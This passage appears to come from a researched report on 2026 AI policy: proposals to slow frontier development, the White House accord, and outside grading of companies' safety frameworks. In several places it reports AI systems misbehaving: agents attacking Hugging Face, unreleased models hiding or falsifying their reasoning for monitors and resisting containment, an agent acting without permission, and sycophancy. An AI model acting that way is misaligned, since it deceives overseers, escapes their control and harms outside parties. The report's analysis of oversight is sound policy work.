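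The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar argument in August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Irving argued that the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger was already so great and one laboratory's decision to stop would make it easier for others to follow. In the example, stopping alone is worth it if the remaining company, no longer under pressure, becomes more than 60 percent safe. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree that a company should stop alone, but said he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

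A company that expects moderate danger can therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first, though people who expect severe danger see that refusal as irrational.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American, the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI standards body.

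Later that month, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as urging the US government to slow AI development. The letter itself, as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), was more cautious, saying society might need "the option to buy time". Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, said he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the current one.

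In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause. He quoted each company's promise to stop if it could not make its models safe. Anthropic had made the promise he quoted in 2023 and removed it six months before his letter. OpenAI had just restricted work on its Astra model but still intended to release it.

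The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that he said AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity within this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's warning, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

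Dario Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

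Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
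3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk and Hassabis also supported a slowdown. OpenAI said it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its own listing.

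President Trump opposed the idea, and his administration did not want to lose the US lead over China. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models, have a separate internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

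The accord could still make a later slowdown easier to check, since it calls for all six companies to accept outside audits. But it covers controls on models, not the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the meeting's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### The employees' fears and the companies' steps by December

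Executives also had to satisfy their own researchers. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI's rebellion phase* in October that any deal with the government or rivals would need the support of the companies' leading scientists, who are scarce and highly paid.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

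The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are. But the behaviour they describe would weaken one of the main safeguards in the companies' plans, monitoring what models write as they reason. Models kept private could also still be used for automated research, where a misaligned model could influence its successors. Anthropic made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

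By early December, Anthropic had gone furthest. It had delayed its next training run, adopted the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research, and let evaluators begin working inside the company. This wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks in August, before Amodei's essay, and its leaders had called for shared limits on superintelligence. Hassabis and Musk had supported a slowdown in principle, but the definite delays came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company set the length of its own delay.

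### Who must agree, and what would end a slowdown

The proposals have little in common beyond the wish for more time.

| Proposal | Who must take part | How others would check | What would start and end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | All the leading laboratories | A credible way of showing that they had slowed, still to be designed | Not specified |
| Sanders, August | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Not specified | Starts immediately, with no stated end |
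| Amodei's plan, September | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Evaluators inside each company | Companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators confirm it |
| OpenAI, November | All the leading laboratories | Developers prove that their safeguards work | Applies before each new capability threshold |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Anthropic alone | Evaluators could check from inside | Starts when training ends and lasts 14 days |

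A joint delay by the companies could look like a violation of US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. That is true of OpenAI's own conduct, but it doesn't resolve the antitrust risk of a joint delay.

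The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggested using the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors. Companies could then share safety methods, pay for an independent body to verify what they were doing, and follow a common procedure for delays. But the government would have to cooperate, and in September it was telling the companies to press ahead.

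China is a harder case. Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

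The race model partly supports Amodei, because a leader can use its lead to improve safety. He also wants to keep the export controls that slow Chinese developers, which could increase the lead. But the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), so a policy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. A lead of 0.3 at *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.6 at *e* = 1 both give a safety level of 0.6. Amodei reports that the White House has taken one modest step to reduce tension by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

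A slowdown can end on a set date or when somebody has shown that it is safe to continue. Anthropic's waiting period ends after 14 days, which makes it easy to check, but it ends even if nobody has learned anything. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about its length. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waiting periods would add 84 days.

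Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first step. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Even this probably overstates the delay, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while it waited.

Mowshowitz prefers a rule that developers must make a safety case before they continue, though he accepts that it would be harder to put into practice. The length of the delay would then depend on the danger, since a company with a good safety case could move quickly and one without it would have to stop. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to judge the safety case, and a developer that judged its own could end the slowdown whenever it wanted.

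### The case for an international halt

Some critics want governments to force companies to stop frontier development. Häggström compares Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that if the driver can't tell where the edge is, the only safe course is to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also want an international ban on building superintelligence. In 2025, colleagues at their institute published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer.

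Supporters of a halt don't want companies to have a veto, because companies lose the most from a halt and can always find a reason to delay it. Under Amodei's plan, companies help negotiate the limits, so a reluctant company could delay or weaken an agreement. States can bind every developer at once, so that none gains an advantage by continuing while the others stop. They also have a practical way to enforce a halt, because chip production is concentrated and large data centres are hard to hide.

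Amodei calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits from AI, fears that an authoritarian state would get ahead, and thinks careful developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Verifying compliance would also become harder over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the cap or police research itself, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

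A ban on building stronger models might deprive researchers of what they could learn from the next generation, but they could still study existing models. Amodei says today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports combining considerable effort to restrain AI's capabilities with continued technical safety work, especially on making automated alignment researchers safe.

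The choice depends on how dangerous the next few generations of AI are and how well anyone can detect the danger in time. Amodei's plan could work if problems appear early and evaluators notice them. If the first clear warning might come too late to act on, slowing down only delays the disaster. But a treaty would take years to negotiate, and Irving doubts that there is enough time. Meanwhile, companies that want a halt could stop on their own, as he urges, or at least not lobby against one.

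### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some observers are suspicious of AI companies that warn about their own products. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, cited experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Trent thinks pacing the frontier works as a "moat" that protects the companies already there from new competitors.

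Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. In Karpf's view, Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and Anthropic's decision not to delay its share listing shows the limits of his concern.

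*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies to people who think AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, distract attention from present harms or win favourable rules. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

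Alexander also shows that people were warning about the risks before the companies existed. Amodei joined a long discussion of the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. At OpenAI in 2017, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

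This is strong evidence that the danger wasn't invented, but it does little to answer the Associated Press's sources, who mainly worried about who would write the rules. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still favour the remedies that burden his own company least. Hedley's story supports that concern, since it shows commercial aims prevailing inside a company whose staff already understood the problem. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but reveals little about why Amodei chose it.

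The companies' support for rules they can't control is better evidence of their motives. Anthropic's record on such rules is mixed. Its draft bill in October would have overridden some state laws. In November Amodei said that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees on both points, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

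Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators at Anthropic are there because the company invited them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law, which would meet the objection if Congress also let them penalise companies that ignored them.

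## How outside assessors grade the companies' plans

Outside evaluators do not yet have legal powers, so they influence AI companies mainly by publishing their judgements. Two non-profits grade the companies' safety work in detail. The Future of Life Institute assesses both conduct and policies, while SaferAI, which specialises in risk management, grades only the written safety frameworks. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but find serious gaps even in those companies' plans.

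### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report concerns. They relied mainly on public documents and news reports, but also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Yi Zeng, graded each company in six areas. A company's overall score is its average across those areas, with an A counting as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

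The table compares the results with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
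| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's score hardly changed, but its letter grade fell because the score dropped below 2.3, where a C+ starts. xAI's decline was larger, with lower grades in four of the six areas.

Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, and its safety research. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which scored higher than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper is an explicit strategy, even if it has gaps, so the finding is hard to accept literally for that company. Other comments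 suggest that the reviewers had read the companies' plans and expected them to fail. One called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", meaning that a developer that finds a hidden aim inside a network still has to do something about it.

One reviewer also questioned alignment as the main strategy, reasoning that chatbots that encouraged users' delusions and models that helped hackers were arguably too well aligned, since they gave people what they asked for. But OpenAI never intended GPT-4o to flatter its users, so its sycophancy was an alignment failure by most developers' definition. The hacking example is stronger, because a perfectly obedient model would still help hackers.

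The reviewers were harshest about broken promises. They said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- after it dropped its promise, apparently because the reviewers gave more weight to the framework's detail and outside review. Russell, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His accusation goes further than the policies, which allow a company to release a model without proving it safe but contain no plan to release one it knows to be unsafe.

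Reviewers also complained that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use. It said the testing had finished only after a period of broad use by its staff. A company that works in this order learns of some dangers after exposing itself to them.

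Reviewers can't investigate some of the conduct they grade. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. If he didn't know, reviewers working from public documents have little chance of finding out. Anthropic still got a B- for current harms, the best grade in that area.

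The evidence stops at 3 June, so the reviewers had not seen the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's August pause, or Anthropic's decisions to admit outside evaluators and delay a training run. In early December, the July edition was still the newest one listed among the Future of Life Institute's recent projects.

The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accompanied the July edition with a warning that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", and that several of the reviewers are significantly worried about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a statement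 the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. These are two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so they probably moved the overall scores very little. But outsiders can't check, because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

### SaferAI's marks for twelve frameworks

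SaferAI's grades are easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gives the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The table shows the results for the leading developers and for G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third.

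| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
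| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8 percent. The bottom row shows that a hypothetical company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Copying would help more in some of the four groups than in others. In governance, the imaginary company would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent, because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to use risk officers, auditors and board committees. Most AI companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, it would score only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed may not exist yet.

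Under one criterion, assessors grade whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for every kind of risk its framework covers. A description in words is enough. The assessors choose one of seven scores between 0 and 100 percent. A score of 10 percent means the company barely acknowledges the subject, and 75 percent means it covers the subject well, with minor gaps.

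| Company | What it wrote | What the assessors made of it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Covers each area of risk | 75% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Has a number, but no tolerance for loss of control | 50% |
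| Google DeepMind | A "heightened risk of severe harm" | Leaves the terms undefined and excludes misalignment | 10% |

Meta's score looks generous, because Meta listed the disasters it fears without stating how large a chance of them it would accept. A separate criterion covers that omission and requires a tolerance that combines severity with probability. Meta got 10 percent on it, for hoping that people would learn to quantify risks, and no company did better. Almost every company scored zero on whether it had asked outsiders or the public what level of risk was acceptable. With these criteria included, Meta's score for setting a risk tolerance fell to 22 percent, still the highest of the twelve. For full marks, a company would have to write something like "less than a 1 percent chance a year of a cyberattack that causes over $500 million in damage" and explain how it arrived at the figure.

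The median score for safeguards against loss of control was even lower, at 6 percent. No company scored above 10 percent on searching for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The lack of that promise has since had consequences. For example, Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence from a published assessment.

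The numbers depend on SaferAI's choices too. If governance didn't count, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at about 23 percent, and G42 would fall behind both, to about 20. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. They took their criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both works. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an aspiration and accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore measures how close it comes to one group's ideal, and doesn't mean that it has done a third of what safety requires.

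### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to the frameworks in general in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Speaking for themselves rather than the institute, they compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines she can detect, gets better at detecting them, and allows for those she can't detect. They think the companies make a fair attempt to avoid the dangers they can detect, a weaker attempt to get better at detecting them, and almost no attempt to allow for the rest.

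A framework can fail at each step, since the list of dangers may omit one, the test may miss an ability, and the safeguard may not work. Tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do, but companies often write as if the results were exact. Google DeepMind, for instance, described measures for models "reaching" a threshold. Collman and colleagues recommend "assessed as reaching" instead.

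An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of the three steps has a 10 percent chance of failing:

chance that the company contains the danger = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

A company that considered only the safeguard would put the figure at 90 percent and miss a risk larger than the one it counted.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out commitments on highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand the danger well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues object that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. They also noticed that Anthropic had deleted an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a promise no other company had made.

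The assessors want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it creates and the reliability of its tests and safeguards, and to state how much risk it is willing to leave in place. They suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would frighten investors and lawmakers.

One objection is that a probability for unknown dangers would be a guess, and that a precise-looking guess can mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' number was badly wrong, which supports the objection, but because both groups gave numbers, anyone could see that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand. When an AI company calls a risk "low", its engineers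 and executives can agree on the word while meaning very different probabilities.

The essay covers five documents from December 2023 to March 2025, all of which the companies have since revised or replaced, so some of its complaints are out of date. For example, Google DeepMind used to treat automated AI research mainly as something outsiders might misuse, but it now also applies safeguards to its own use. The essay's central complaint still holds, because none of the leading companies publishes a probability of catastrophe at which it would stop.

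Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so no framework like the current ones could satisfy them. But their argument about missing estimates doesn't depend on that belief, because someone who thinks the danger is small should also want to see the calculation.

### Meta and xAI

Meta has improved its written policy more than its record. The framework it published in April 2026 sets three levels of risk and covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta then applied those levels to a model called Muse Spark. Its staff concluded that without safeguards it posed a "high" risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which Meta permits release.

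The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how harm could occur, but said the company had not disclosed its thresholds and gave the board no stated power over releases. Stelling and colleagues found a clear promise in Meta's 2025 framework to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. The promise would therefore not apply if a rival already offered an equally dangerous model. The institute's reviewers say Meta has since weakened the promise further.

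Reviewers found reasons to doubt Meta in its conduct outside frontier research. They cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that forbids a former employee to criticise the company. Such enforcement matters because a framework that depends on staff raising concerns will work badly if the company punishes people for speaking.

xAI combines some good analysis with very little commitment to act on it. Stelling and colleagues judged its account of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon the best in any framework, because xAI named the particular steps at which its models should withhold help. It also promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who go to the government. But xAI scored 5 percent for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve companies.

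xAI also loosened its framework as its models became more capable. A draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, a commitment to outside testing of safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. It published no model card with the release, despite having committed to share test results. In the final version of the framework, published in August, xAI removed the capability thresholds and the commitment to outside testing, and wrote that it "may" notify the authorities.

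The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They gave the company a failing grade on current harms, partly because people had reportedly used Grok to create sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI also skipped the institute's survey for the first time. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported a California safety bill in 2024, but the reviewers distinguished his personal statements from his company's conduct.

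### Mistral and the defence of open weights

Mistral, a French company, finished last in the index. It agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but hasn't done so, and its leaders play down the risk of catastrophe. The reviewers found no tests for dangerous abilities in the documentation for the company's Mistral Large 3 model.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its business customers can adapt the models and add the safety controls that suit them. The company also sees a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

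That argument has some merit. One of the index's indicators is whether a company prevents users from training away a model's safeguards, which no company can guarantee once it has published the weights. Outside researchers can also examine an open model thoroughly without the developer's permission. And if Mistral's models are weaker than those already on sale, publishing them may add little danger.

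But most of Mistral's low grades have nothing to do with open weights. A company that publishes its weights can still test for dangerous abilities first, explain its decision and protect whistleblowers. It has more reason to test beforehand than a company that can switch its model off, because it can't recall a model once the weights are published. The test results would also be the best evidence for Mistral's view that its models add little risk. Mistral's reply also concerns customers who want safety controls, while the danger of misuse comes from people who would remove them.

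The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a safeguard better suited to open models. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would learn less about them.

This is a real sacrifice, since the same knowledge helps people who defend computers. It is also a modest safeguard, because a model that is good at programming can work out much about hacking for itself, and anyone with the weights can train it on the missing material. The index left out Moonshot because the institute had chosen companies largely from an April 2026 leaderboard. By December, Moonshot's model led the open-weight field, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

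### Chinese developers and the state's rules

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks either, but they face more binding rules than American companies did when those companies wrote theirs. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for this reason. National rules on generative AI and related services require a company to file details of its algorithms with the state, assess a service's security before launch, record where its training data came from, label AI-generated content and make its models refuse certain requests. Regulators can suspend a service, revoke a licence, or fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover.

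China's technical standards, which add detail to the rules, are formally voluntary, but companies treat them as requirements because regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. A Chinese developer has less need for a voluntary policy to show that it takes rules seriously. It might also see little point in publicly promising what the state may soon require in a different form.

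These rules leave out most of what a frontier safety framework is meant to cover. According to the institute's summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists weapons, deception and self-replication among potentially dangerous abilities, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. A national policy document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, recommends regular testing for loss of control and special care with knowledge about weapons. It has no legal force, but it probably indicates what regulators will ask for next.

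The three companies have filled this gap to different degrees. Alibaba did better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks and was fairly open about its models' tendency to misbehave. Reviewers also thought it responded properly when one of its agents acted without permission. Z.ai answered the institute's survey. It has a safety team and some protection against misbehaviour by models it uses internally. It reported a hacking score for its GLM-5 model, but as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai said in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but reviewers still failed it in that area the following July. Reviewers found even less to assess at DeepSeek.

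All three have signed a set of Chinese industry commitments to evaluate safety and prevent misuse in high-risk fields. One reviewer called the commitments generic. The panel also objected to leaving existential safety to the government, describing this as "complete passivity". That criticism is fair where the government has set no rule, because a developer will usually learn about a new model's abilities before any regulator does. It would be much weaker if China made its recommendations on loss of control binding.

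### Where grades and conduct differ

SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the index put Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 against 1.32. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, whereas other assessors also count research and published test results. SaferAI's scores are therefore more useful for judging what a company has promised, and the index for judging what it has done.

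A written commitment is also weak evidence of what a company will do. SaferAI gave the pause commitment in Anthropic's May 2025 policy 50 percent, a score no company exceeded. No one could have predicted from this score that Anthropic would remove the commitment nine months later, or that it would delay a training run in November 2026, when its policy no longer required it to.

Because assessors grade documents, a company can raise its score by writing a better plan without improving its safety practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may have practices worth copying, but also that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out.

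Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted attempts at misuse far better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5. These results agree with the index on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but Google's result is worse than its overall C would suggest. Google's framework alone would not have revealed this.

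### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the standard behind the existential safety grades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because institutions take time to adopt new tools and regulate their use. They don't expect a superintelligence to escape human control, and they think how a company would control one is the wrong question to ask. Kapoor helped write an earlier index of AI companies' transparency, so the two don't object to grading in general.

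They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A bank can use a very capable model without letting it move money unsupervised. Audits, limits on access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs work on badly designed systems as well as malicious ones, so safety need not depend on solving alignment. They would also put many defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter may catch the fraud. They prefer spreading defences across society to restricting powerful models to a few companies, which puts them closer to Mistral than to the index's reviewers.

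Without the existential safety grades, the three leading companies would score higher, but their order would stay the same. Mistral would still have failed four of the remaining five areas. Accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's view would therefore affect what the grades mean more than how the companies rank. On their view, an F for existential safety would be little cause for alarm, because it would show only that a company has no plan for a very unlikely event.

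The events of 2026 partly support this view. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through familiar security failures, including an unpatched flaw and monitors that weren't running, and better conventional controls might have stopped them. But the comparison with electricity is limited, because the agents found the flaw themselves and hundreds of them took part in the attack. Controls on such systems have to withstand an opponent that looks for weaknesses, even as it becomes more capable.

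AI companies are also giving their systems more power than the bank in the example would, including a part in research on the next models. Narayanan and Kapoor would advise limiting that access and keeping people in charge of it. A company that took this advice would need to set out in its safety framework which tasks to withhold from its models, who could change that decision, and what to do if a rival withheld less.
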